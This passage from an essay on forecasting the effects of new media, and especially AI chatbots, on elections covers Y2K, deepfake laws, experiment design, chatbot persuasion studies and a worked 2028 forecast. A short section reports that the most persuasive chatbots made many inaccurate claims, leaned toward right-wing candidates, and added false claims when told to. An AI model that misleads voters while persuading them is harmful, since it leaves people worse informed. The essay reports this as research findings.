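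The event still counts as "did not happen", but this can change the verdict on the forecaster if, and only if, they gave a low probability at the time. Chesney and Citron wrote that deepfakes were "bound to" tip an outcome, so they can't later say they meant 1%. A forecaster who did say 1% may have been right to raise the alarm, since a small chance of overturning a national election can justify a lot of precaution.

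### Predictions that prevent themselves

Meneses argues that warnings helped keep deepfakes from doing harm in 2020, which would make those warnings self-defeating predictions. One way to test such a claim is to compare places that took precautions with places that faced the same threat without them. If both escaped harm, the precautions probably weren't the reason. Another way is to check the dates, because precautions can't explain why nothing happened before anyone took them.

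The best-known test case is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in systems from payrolls to power plants. Organizations worldwide spent as much as $500 billion on the problem, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of this money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but neither country had serious failures. Small businesses that had done nothing also reopened with few problems. Meadows (2000) made the same comparison within weeks of the new year, writing that the self-congratulatory explanation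 "lost all credibility" as midnight passed safely through Asia and Russia.

But Italy had done more than it seemed. Umpleby (2001) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that when the Italian coordinator began to call key utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies had been working with them without informing the government. American and European organizations helped repair essential equipment in Russia and Ukraine, where operators also ran some power plants by hand. Countries that started late could save time by looking only for equipment that others had found vulnerable.

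Quiggin replies that if borrowing other people's fixes worked so well, Australia should have done that too, instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. That is a good argument about cost, but it doesn't show that the fixes were unnecessary, since somebody had to work them out before anyone could borrow them.

The timing of the failures is stronger evidence for Quiggin's view. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their software had to handle the new date early. One consultancy had predicted that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, yet nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year. More than 70% of American companies did report glitches before January 2000, but they fixed them so quickly that the public hardly noticed. The bug was real, and repairs probably prevented some serious failures in critical systems. But the experience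 of small businesses suggests that most of the other repairs could have waited until something broke, and the predicted collapse probably wouldn't have happened even without the repairs. Quiggin had doubted the danger in print in 1999, so he was also defending his own forecast.

A similar comparison for deepfakes would be between US states with and without laws on them, but nobody seems to have compared the harm in the two groups. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* counted 16 states that had passed laws on AI in campaigns around the time of the 2024 election. By August 2026, 29 had laws on election deepfakes in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Most require a disclosure, while Minnesota, Texas and Maryland have bans, two of which apply only for a set period before an election. But fakes cross state lines as easily as Y2K fixes crossed borders,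 and Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* called the laws "largely symbolic" because it found no apparent prosecutions. If the two groups of states turned out much the same, that might show only that nobody enforced the laws.

In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in elections. That October, an analysis by the Munich Security Conference (2024) listed action by lawmakers and companies first among four reasons why AI disinformation "fell flat". The conference hosted the signing, so it has some interest in the accord's success. But Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia had all voted before the companies signed, and no known fake decided those elections either, so the accord can't explain those outcomes.

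It is also unclear how much the companies did afterwards. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that fewer than half of the 27 signatories had sent a progress report to the accord's website, and that outsiders often couldn't verify the claims in the reports that were sent. The accord may have stopped some fakes later in the year, but it can't explain why the year began quietly.

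Even when a warning passes both tests, the scorer records the event as "did not happen" and notes that precautions may have prevented it. A forecaster can avoid the problem by giving two probabilities, such as a 20% chance of serious harm if nobody acts and 5% if people do. The scorer then uses the one that matches what people did.

### Effects that experiments cannot see

Several of the more reassuring verdicts on social media rely on experiments that found little or no effect. Such experiments miss anything that affects users and non-users alike. To see why, suppose that a person's trust in elections depends both on whether that person uses a new medium and on how many other people do:

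trust = *a* − *b* × (own use) − *c* × (share of the country using it)

Own use is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else. The share of the country using the medium is the same for both groups, so the last term disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The experiment therefore measures *b*, but the loss from going from a country where nobody uses the medium to one where everybody does is *b* + *c*. If *b* is one point and *c* is six, a flawless experiment will find a loss of one point when the medium has caused a loss of seven. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of *b* more precise but doesn't help estimate *c*.

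*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, uses vaccines to explain the problem. A small trial measures how well a vaccine protects the people who get it, but it can't measure how much safer unvaccinated people become once most of the population is vaccinated. The researchers who ran the 2020 experiments with Meta acknowledged this limit. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger quotes them as saying that the design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning changes to the system as a whole.

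*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) lists several ways a medium can affect people who don't use it. For example, users pass on what they have seen, and institutions adapt to the medium. The paper is about teenagers' mental health, but the argument also applies to politics, where the institutions include parties and newsrooms.

Local newspapers are probably the clearest political case. Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* describes how the internet took their print advertising and many closed. People who had never been online lost their local paper too, so an experiment that paid people to stay offline would not have detected the loss. The article also mocks early reassurance about the internet, including Pew's 2004 finding that users weren't shutting themselves in echo chambers. That is unfair to Pew, since later studies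 of browsing mostly supported the finding. Pew had answered a narrower question, and the harm to newspapers had nothing to do with echo chambers.

Taking a medium away may also fail to undo its effects, as the experiment with X's algorithm suggested. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare this to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop using it for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

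Studies that compare whole regions can detect some of these wider effects, because the share of people using the medium varies by region. Bak-Coleman and colleagues summarize research based on differences in local internet access or social media use, and find a fairly consistent pattern of lower trust, more hate crimes, and more polarisation or support for populists. But if a national party changes its tone because of social media, people in every region hear the new tone, so a regional comparison misses the change.

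Comparing countries would include that change, but it is much less precise. Suppose 15 countries adopt a medium early and 15 adopt it late, and that trust typically rises or falls by about ten points in each country for unrelated reasons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups would extend about seven points on either side of the estimate, so the study could easily miss a real loss of five. Countries that adopt early also tend to be richer, which may affect trust. Felton suggests randomly assigning whole groups of people instead, and thinks such trials could be valuable for studying generative AI. They would capture effects within a school or a town, but not effects on a national party.

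A forecaster whose prediction failed can always say that the harm was of a kind that experiments can't measure. Rereading the original prediction shows whether that defense holds. If the prediction was about how exposed people would vote, the experiments are a fair test and the low score is justified. If it was about trust, parties or the press as a whole, a null result from an experiment on individuals justifies only a rating of "cannot be checked". In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), for example, Nate Persily of Stanford said that Americans were losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI "exacerbates that trend". No experiment on individual ads could refute this. A further fall in trust wouldn't confirm it either, because Persily was describing a decline already under way.

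### Surviving cases

Because the predictions neglect weak democracies, a new medium can look safer than it is. Suppose a medium helps to destroy five of 20 fragile democracies and none of 80 stable ones. Researchers who study only countries that still hold free elections will find 95 surviving democracies and no collapses. They might conclude that the medium is harmless, although it helped to end a quarter of the fragile democracies. Real research also tends to favor surviving democracies, because researchers need honest election returns and the freedom to publish.

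A prediction that a new medium would upend democracy may score too low if the scorer looks mainly at stable democracies. Someone scoring these predictions could start with every country that held competitive elections when the medium arrived, including those that later stopped holding them, and spend the most time on the fragile ones. Meletis and colleagues recommend a similar approach to looking for disease in livestock, concentrating on the herds where infection is most likely.

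The result wouldn't necessarily be alarming. The Munich Security Conference's analysis found more AI content in the 2024 elections in Pakistan, Indonesia and India than in Europe, but most of it wasn't meant to deceive. Some of it let jailed candidates address voters, which may have helped democracy. The record can also overrepresent disasters. Researchers have studied German radio so closely because of what the Nazis did, and a fragile democracy where radio did no harm would have attracted much less interest.

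This bias doesn't change whether a prediction about a particular country was right. A forecast that social media wouldn't decide an American election was no less correct because another country was more vulnerable. But the record as a whole is much weaker evidence about fragile democracies than about stable ones.

### Is AI different?

If AI differs in kind from earlier media, the record of past predictions is a poor guide to it. The best argument for a difference in kind is that radio, television and online ads deliver messages prepared in advance, whereas a chatbot can answer the objection a voter has just raised. It can also seem like a friend. The greatest concern in the Munich Security Conference's analysis is companion bots, which companies design to build relationships with users, because people find disinformation more persuasive when it comes from someone they trust.

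AI systems can also take actions. Just Security warns that automated "grassroots" messages could flood politicians' offices and hide what real constituents want. This would damage democracy even if no voters changed their minds.

Chatbots may also avoid the limit on attention that stopped Etzioni's "tsunami", because people go to them with questions. Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information. If millions of people ask the same chatbot, a bias in its answers pushes them all in the same direction, whereas opposing ads partly cancel out.

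The usual reply to alarm about AI is that people also thought radio, television and the Simulmatics computer would transform politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper treats this alarm as another instance of the cycle Orben described.

That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't conclusive, because the earlier media had different effects. Radio seems to have raised turnout slightly, and television lowered it. There are also only four earlier media to learn from. Even if none of them had upended democracy, the calculation for rare events would put the upper bound on the probability that the next one will at about 53%.

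The kinds of mistakes forecasters have made are more useful than their overall score. They have repeatedly overestimated how much new media would persuade people, which is a strong reason to doubt predictions that chatbots will talk millions of people into changing their votes. There is no comparable record for predictions about what AI agents might do to election offices or legislatures, so past errors about persuasion aren't a reason to doubt them.

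The 2026 midterms are weak evidence for either side. The $187 million that Deck reported was spent on ads, which can't converse with voters even if AI made them. Javaid's conclusion that the ads didn't sway voters therefore applies to a new way of producing traditional campaign ads, not to AI that converses with voters.

Experiments have shown that chatbots can change some people's opinions, but better evidence of a break from the past would be a field experiment in which voters chose to use a chatbot and still voted differently weeks later. The case would be stronger if the effect grew as more people used chatbots, and if rival campaigns with equally good tools couldn't cancel it. A confirmed case of AI agents preventing an election office from doing its work would also count, even if no voter changed sides.

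The sceptics' case would be stronger if chatbots became as common a source of political news as television and their effects still faded before election day. It would also be stronger if trust fell no faster in places where people used chatbots heavily than in similar places where they didn't. Both sides could agree on a test now, as Crootof and Hwang did in 2018. They might set a deadline of 2032 and count any change in vote share of at least one point, provided that at least half of voters were using chatbots for election information by then.

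## Making better forecasts of AI's effect on elections

Agreeing on the terms of a bet makes a forecast easy to score, but to choose the right side, a forecaster needs to know whose predictions deserve weight and how strongly chatbots have influenced people in experiments.

### How well experts forecast

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, these experts did only slightly better than if they had given every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory.

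Forecasters did better in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. About an hour of training in probability made their forecasts roughly 10% more accurate, and working in teams also helped. The top 2% each year were called superforecasters, and most of them stayed well ahead the following year, which luck alone can't explain. But most of the questions closed within a year, and being good at predicting whether two countries will sign a treaty by June may not help someone predict what a technology will do to public trust over a decade.

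*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested forecasts of gradual change. In spring 2020, 86 teams of researchers received about three years of data on 12 measures of American society, including polarisation and support for each party, and forecast the next 12 months. The teams clearly beat all three simple statistical methods used for comparison on only one measure. They beat 802 members of the public on four, including polarisation.

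Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with newer data and beat the simple methods on five measures. But this time their errors on polarisation were about twice as large as those from extending a straight line through past figures. Only one of the best teams from the first round was among the winners of the second. The pandemic made it an unusual year, but it affected the simple methods' forecasts too. Teams tended to do better if they knew the subject, combined several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

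*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well each message had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance, and so did highly experienced practitioners, even though persuasion is their job. The public expected the messages to have much larger effects than they did. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage.

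The professionals' main strength may therefore be knowing that effects are usually small, though even they can overestimate them. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups predicted larger effects than the messages had.

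Theories of persuasion don't help much either. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 ad experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. Popular ideas about what makes an ad persuasive did not predict well which ads worked. Campaigns that can afford to test their ads and then show the best ones widely have an advantage over those that rely on a consultant's instinct.

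Some groups of experts already make forecasts about democracy that researchers could score. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and to give probabilities for specific events. The ratings depend partly on the experts' mood, as the democracy indices do. The probabilities are more useful because researchers can later compare them with what happened, with the base rate and with ordinary citizens' answers.

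Recent panels on AI have underestimated the technology, the opposite of the mistake most forecasters of new media made. In 2022, superforecasters in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an average chance of about 2% that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave about 9%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025, so the Brier scores for those averages were about 0.95 and 0.84. This is only one question, but it suggests that a forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate its effect on voters.

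### Arguing with a chatbot

Experiments in which people discuss politics with a chatbot are the evidence most likely to overturn the pattern of small effects. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to language models instructed to change their minds. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

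A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Giving models information about a participant's views, and in some versions also age, party and other traits, increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence helped much more, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

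Training also mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, whereas a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6. The researchers made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most promising reply at each turn. A forecaster who watches only the largest companies' newest models, or a law that covers only those companies, could therefore miss an important change.

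Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which more than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that favored one candidate for president or prime minister. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a brief chat moved people in all three countries toward the candidate they had liked less. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary on both sets of experiments, notes that the effects on opinions about candidates were several points smaller than those on issues and weakest in the United States. The chatbots did not increase support among people who already favored a candidate.

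The American result is the most useful one for a forecast about 2028. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. This is an average shift on a 100-point scale, not the percentage of them who would have voted for Harris. A hundred Trump supporters could each move from 5 to 8.9 and all still vote for Trump, or about four could switch sides completely while the rest didn't move.

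### Out-arguing the experts

Argyle concluded from the 2025 experiments that AI was "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader" on a typical issue. That conclusion was out of date within months, at least for text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions. The experts could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from.

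The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short replies at a human pace, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The advantage may therefore be much smaller in a spoken conversation or with a voter who reads only two lines.

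The AI also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could keep a £1 bonus or give it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But giving a small amount to an uncontroversial charity is very different from voting.

Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the newer studies, and about two-thirds of those who had discussed policies answered. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.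 The effect on donations had also disappeared.

A surviving effect of 1.9 points is impressive for a single chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Because the effect fades, a conversation in January would have little influence left by November, but one in the last week of the campaign could still have most of its effect when the person voted. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

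### Were the facts true?

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to check more than 466,000 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. It rated about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions as inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

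Lying isn't necessarily what makes a chatbot persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims may be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. But people don't seem to notice them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

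According to Argyle, the chatbots in Lin's experiments made more false claims when they supported right-wing candidates in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025) also find this worrying in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Forecasters should therefore predict the accuracy of voters' information separately from the vote. Chatbots could leave voters worse informed without changing who wins, or change a few votes while giving mostly correct information.

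### From paid participants to voters

The experiments measured the effect of arguing with a chatbot, which most voters don't do. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That may have put them on guard, but it also held their attention in a way that a campaign can't.

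They also heard only one side, and the researchers didn't test how much of the effect would survive an opponent's reply.

Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of American adults told Pew they had asked chatbots about the elections, and that most of them wanted to know about candidates or issues. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The random error on the 8% figure is therefore only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or a little more after weighting.

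Other surveys give higher figures because they ask different questions. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a poll of 1,892 voters by the firm Change Research in May 2026, found that 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. The poll measured plans rather than actual use, and recruiting through online ads and text messages probably overrepresented people who are comfortable with technology.

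People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined what people had asked ChatGPT and Grok in two collections of conversations, according to Bode and Groome. Between 5 and 18% of the queries were political, and questions about facts such as the election date were much more common than questions about whom to vote for. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported a month before the midterms, though, that some voters ask for a recommendation. Even a factual answer could influence a vote through what it includes or leaves out. But the experiments used chatbots instructed to persuade, so they probably overstate the effect of ordinary answers.

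Chatbots could also reach more people than Pew's 8%, because a campaign can start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Someone who replies might not tell Pew that they had used a chatbot for election information, and might not even know that they had.

### A procedure for forecasters

The question "Will AI disrupt the 2028 election?" has no answer that everyone would accept afterwards. A better question is whether at least 20% of American adults will tell Pew in October 2028 that they have used a chatbot for information about that year's election. The forecaster should also decide in advance what to do if Pew changes the wording or doesn't ask, such as use a second survey or let a named person settle the matter.

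The forecaster next chooses a base rate, preferably before watching any impressive demonstrations. For persuasion, a good starting point is Kalla and Broockman's best guess that campaigns win over one in 800 voters they contact late in a general election. A forecaster can depart from that figure but should give a reason and change it only as much as the reason supports. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as written text, which might justify raising one in 800 to about one in 530, but not to three in 100.

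The forecaster then gives each of the five links its own probability, assuming the earlier links have happened. A single probability for the whole chain can look reasonable even when the forecaster is too doubtful about what AI can do and too confident about how voters will respond. Separate probabilities expose both errors. Forecasters can also check some of them sooner, because a survey can settle a forecast about use or reach long before anyone has a good estimate of changed votes.

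A forecaster predicting effects on people should give a size and a range before an experiment's results are published. Before September 2026, for example, someone could have predicted how much of the AI's 12.9-point effect would remain. A 90% range of 1 to 4 points would have contained the result, while a forecast that the effect would "last" would have counted as correct for almost any result above zero.

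Combining forecasts also helps, as does asking people who know the research. In *Can large language models help predict results*, forecasters tried to predict the effects in a complex behavioral study. Researchers' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.61 with the results, compared with 0.38 for a group recruited at the University of Auckland. The median squared error in the Auckland group was 0.28, but the average of the first forecasts from the 116 people in one half of the group had a squared error of only 0.13. The best AI systems were already close to superforecasters on ForecastBench in early 2026, so a panel could include them at little cost.

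Forecasters should also estimate the probability of harm with and without a given policy, such as a law against chatbots recommending candidates. The difference between the two probabilities is not necessarily the law's effect. Congress might pass such a law only after a scandal, so a forecaster could sensibly expect more harm with the law than without it. To estimate the law's effect, the forecaster has to imagine it passing for a reason unrelated to any scandal.

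Early indicators are useful only if the forecaster writes down beforehand how much each one would change the forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster can easily treat every new survey as confirmation. For chatbots, good indicators include how many people use them during the 2028 primaries, how often those people ask whom to support, and whether the main chatbots lean toward the same party. The most valuable indicator would be a field experiment testing whether chatbots change votes. Because ballots are secret, researchers would have to rely on surveys or randomly assign whole precincts and compare the official counts.

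The last step is to publish the forecasts and, later, the scores. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that only four of 40 breakthroughs predicted by the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had reached $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. One explanation it offers is that nobody had held the magazine to account. That is plausible, although editors who call something a breakthrough aren't necessarily promising $10 billion in sales. If they had named their own measure of success at the start, nobody would need to argue about which measure to use.

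### A hypothetical state in 2028

Suppose that 5 million people in one state vote for president in November 2028, and that 8% of them, or 400,000 people, use a chatbot for election information. Pew found that share among adults in 2026. If 3% of those chatbot users switch from candidate A to candidate B because of what the chatbot told them, 12,000 votes move and the margin between the two candidates changes by 24,000 votes, or 0.48 percentage points.

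A shift of that size could sometimes decide a state. In the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, four state contests had a margin below 0.48 points: Michigan and New Hampshire in 2016, and Georgia and Arizona in 2020. Georgia closely resembles the example, since about 5 million people voted there and Joe Biden won by 11,779 votes. In 2024 the closest state was Wisconsin, with a margin of about 0.9 points, so the same shift would not have changed the winner in any state.

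The 3% is the most doubtful number because it is 24 times Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact. Lin's American result suggests a lower one. Read generously, it implies that 3.9% of the voters who opposed the favored candidate would switch. If those voters are half of all users, about 2% of users would switch. In the experiments on issues, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the same share lasts until the election, the figure falls to about 0.8%. If only a third of users have a conversation as persuasive as the one in the experiment, it falls further, to about 0.26%. The highest rate consistent with Kalla and Broockman's evidence, one in 175 or 0.57%, lies between these last two figures.

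The share of people who use chatbots for election information could easily be higher than 8%. The share of adults who had ever used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026), and about a quarter of Americans now use one every day (Pew Research Center, 2026). If use for election information grew at the same rate as overall use, it would reach about 12% in 2028. The 2028 cases in the table use 20%, a fairly high guess, to allow for greater interest in a presidential election and for conversations that campaigns start.

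A forecast also has to subtract the votes that opposing persuasion wins back. If chatbots or campaign bots on the other side win back two-thirds of the original 12,000 votes, the net shift is 4,000.

| Hypothetical case | Voters using chatbots | Users who switch to one candidate | Share won back by the other side | Net votes moved | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8% | 3% | None | 12,000 | 24,000 (0.48 points) |
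| More users | 20% | 3% | None | 30,000 | 60,000 (1.20 points) |
| Fewer switches | 8% | 0.25% | None | 1,000 | 2,000 (0.04 points) |
| Opposing persuasion | 8% | 3% | Two-thirds | 4,000 | 8,000 (0.16 points) |
| 2028, low | 20% | 0.25% | Four-fifths | 500 | 1,000 (0.02 points) |
| 2028, middle | 20% | 0.5% | Half | 2,500 | 5,000 (0.10 points) |
| 2028, high | 20% | 1.5% | One-fifth | 12,000 | 24,000 (0.48 points) |

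The high case produces the same margin as the starting example, but for different reasons. It requires many users to have persuasive conversations with chatbots in the last days of the campaign, before the effect fades, and most of the chatbots to move users toward the same side.

To turn these shifts into a probability, the forecaster needs to know how often a state is that close. The seven states that campaigns treated as battlegrounds in 2024 held 21 presidential contests between 2016 and 2024, and seven of those had a margin below one point. Suppose the hypothetical state is a similar battleground and that small margins are about equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one point. A shift of *m* points then changes the winner with a probability of about

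½ × ⅓ × *m*

The calculation includes a factor of one half because the shift can change the result only if it helps the candidate who would otherwise have lost. This gives about 0.3% for the low case, 1.7% for the middle case and 8% for the high case.

A reasonable judgement, given how small most persuasion effects have been, is a 60% chance of something like the low case, 30% for the middle case and 10% for the high one. The overall probability is then

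0.6 × 0.3% + 0.3 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 8% ≈ 1.5%

So the forecast is a 1.5% chance that chatbots change the winner in this state, though it would be 0.3% for someone certain of the low case and 8% for someone certain of the high case. The forecast may be slightly too high, since people call these seven states battlegrounds partly because their recent results were close. If only one contest in five had a margin below one percentage point, the forecast would be 0.9%. The chance that chatbots change the winner in at least one of seven such states is higher, up to about 10%.

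This forecast would probably get the verdict "cannot be checked". Even if researchers decided that the winner would have been the same, a Brier score of 0.0002 for a 1.5% forecast would be almost no evidence of skill. The forecaster should therefore publish it alongside forecasts whose outcomes will be known, such as a 35% chance that Pew's figure reaches 20% in October 2028.

A large field experiment before the election could change the forecast considerably. Suppose it finds a clear effect on votes, a result five times as likely in the high case as in either of the other cases. The probability of the high case would rise from 10% to about 36%, and the chance of a different winner from 1.5% to about 3.4%. Evidence that the leading chatbots all favor the same candidate would also raise that chance, because less of the effect would cancel out. If repeated conversations added nothing, or if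 both parties had equally effective chatbots, the low case would become more likely. If one candidate led the state by ten points in October, the chance that chatbots would change the winner would be close to zero, however persuasive they were.
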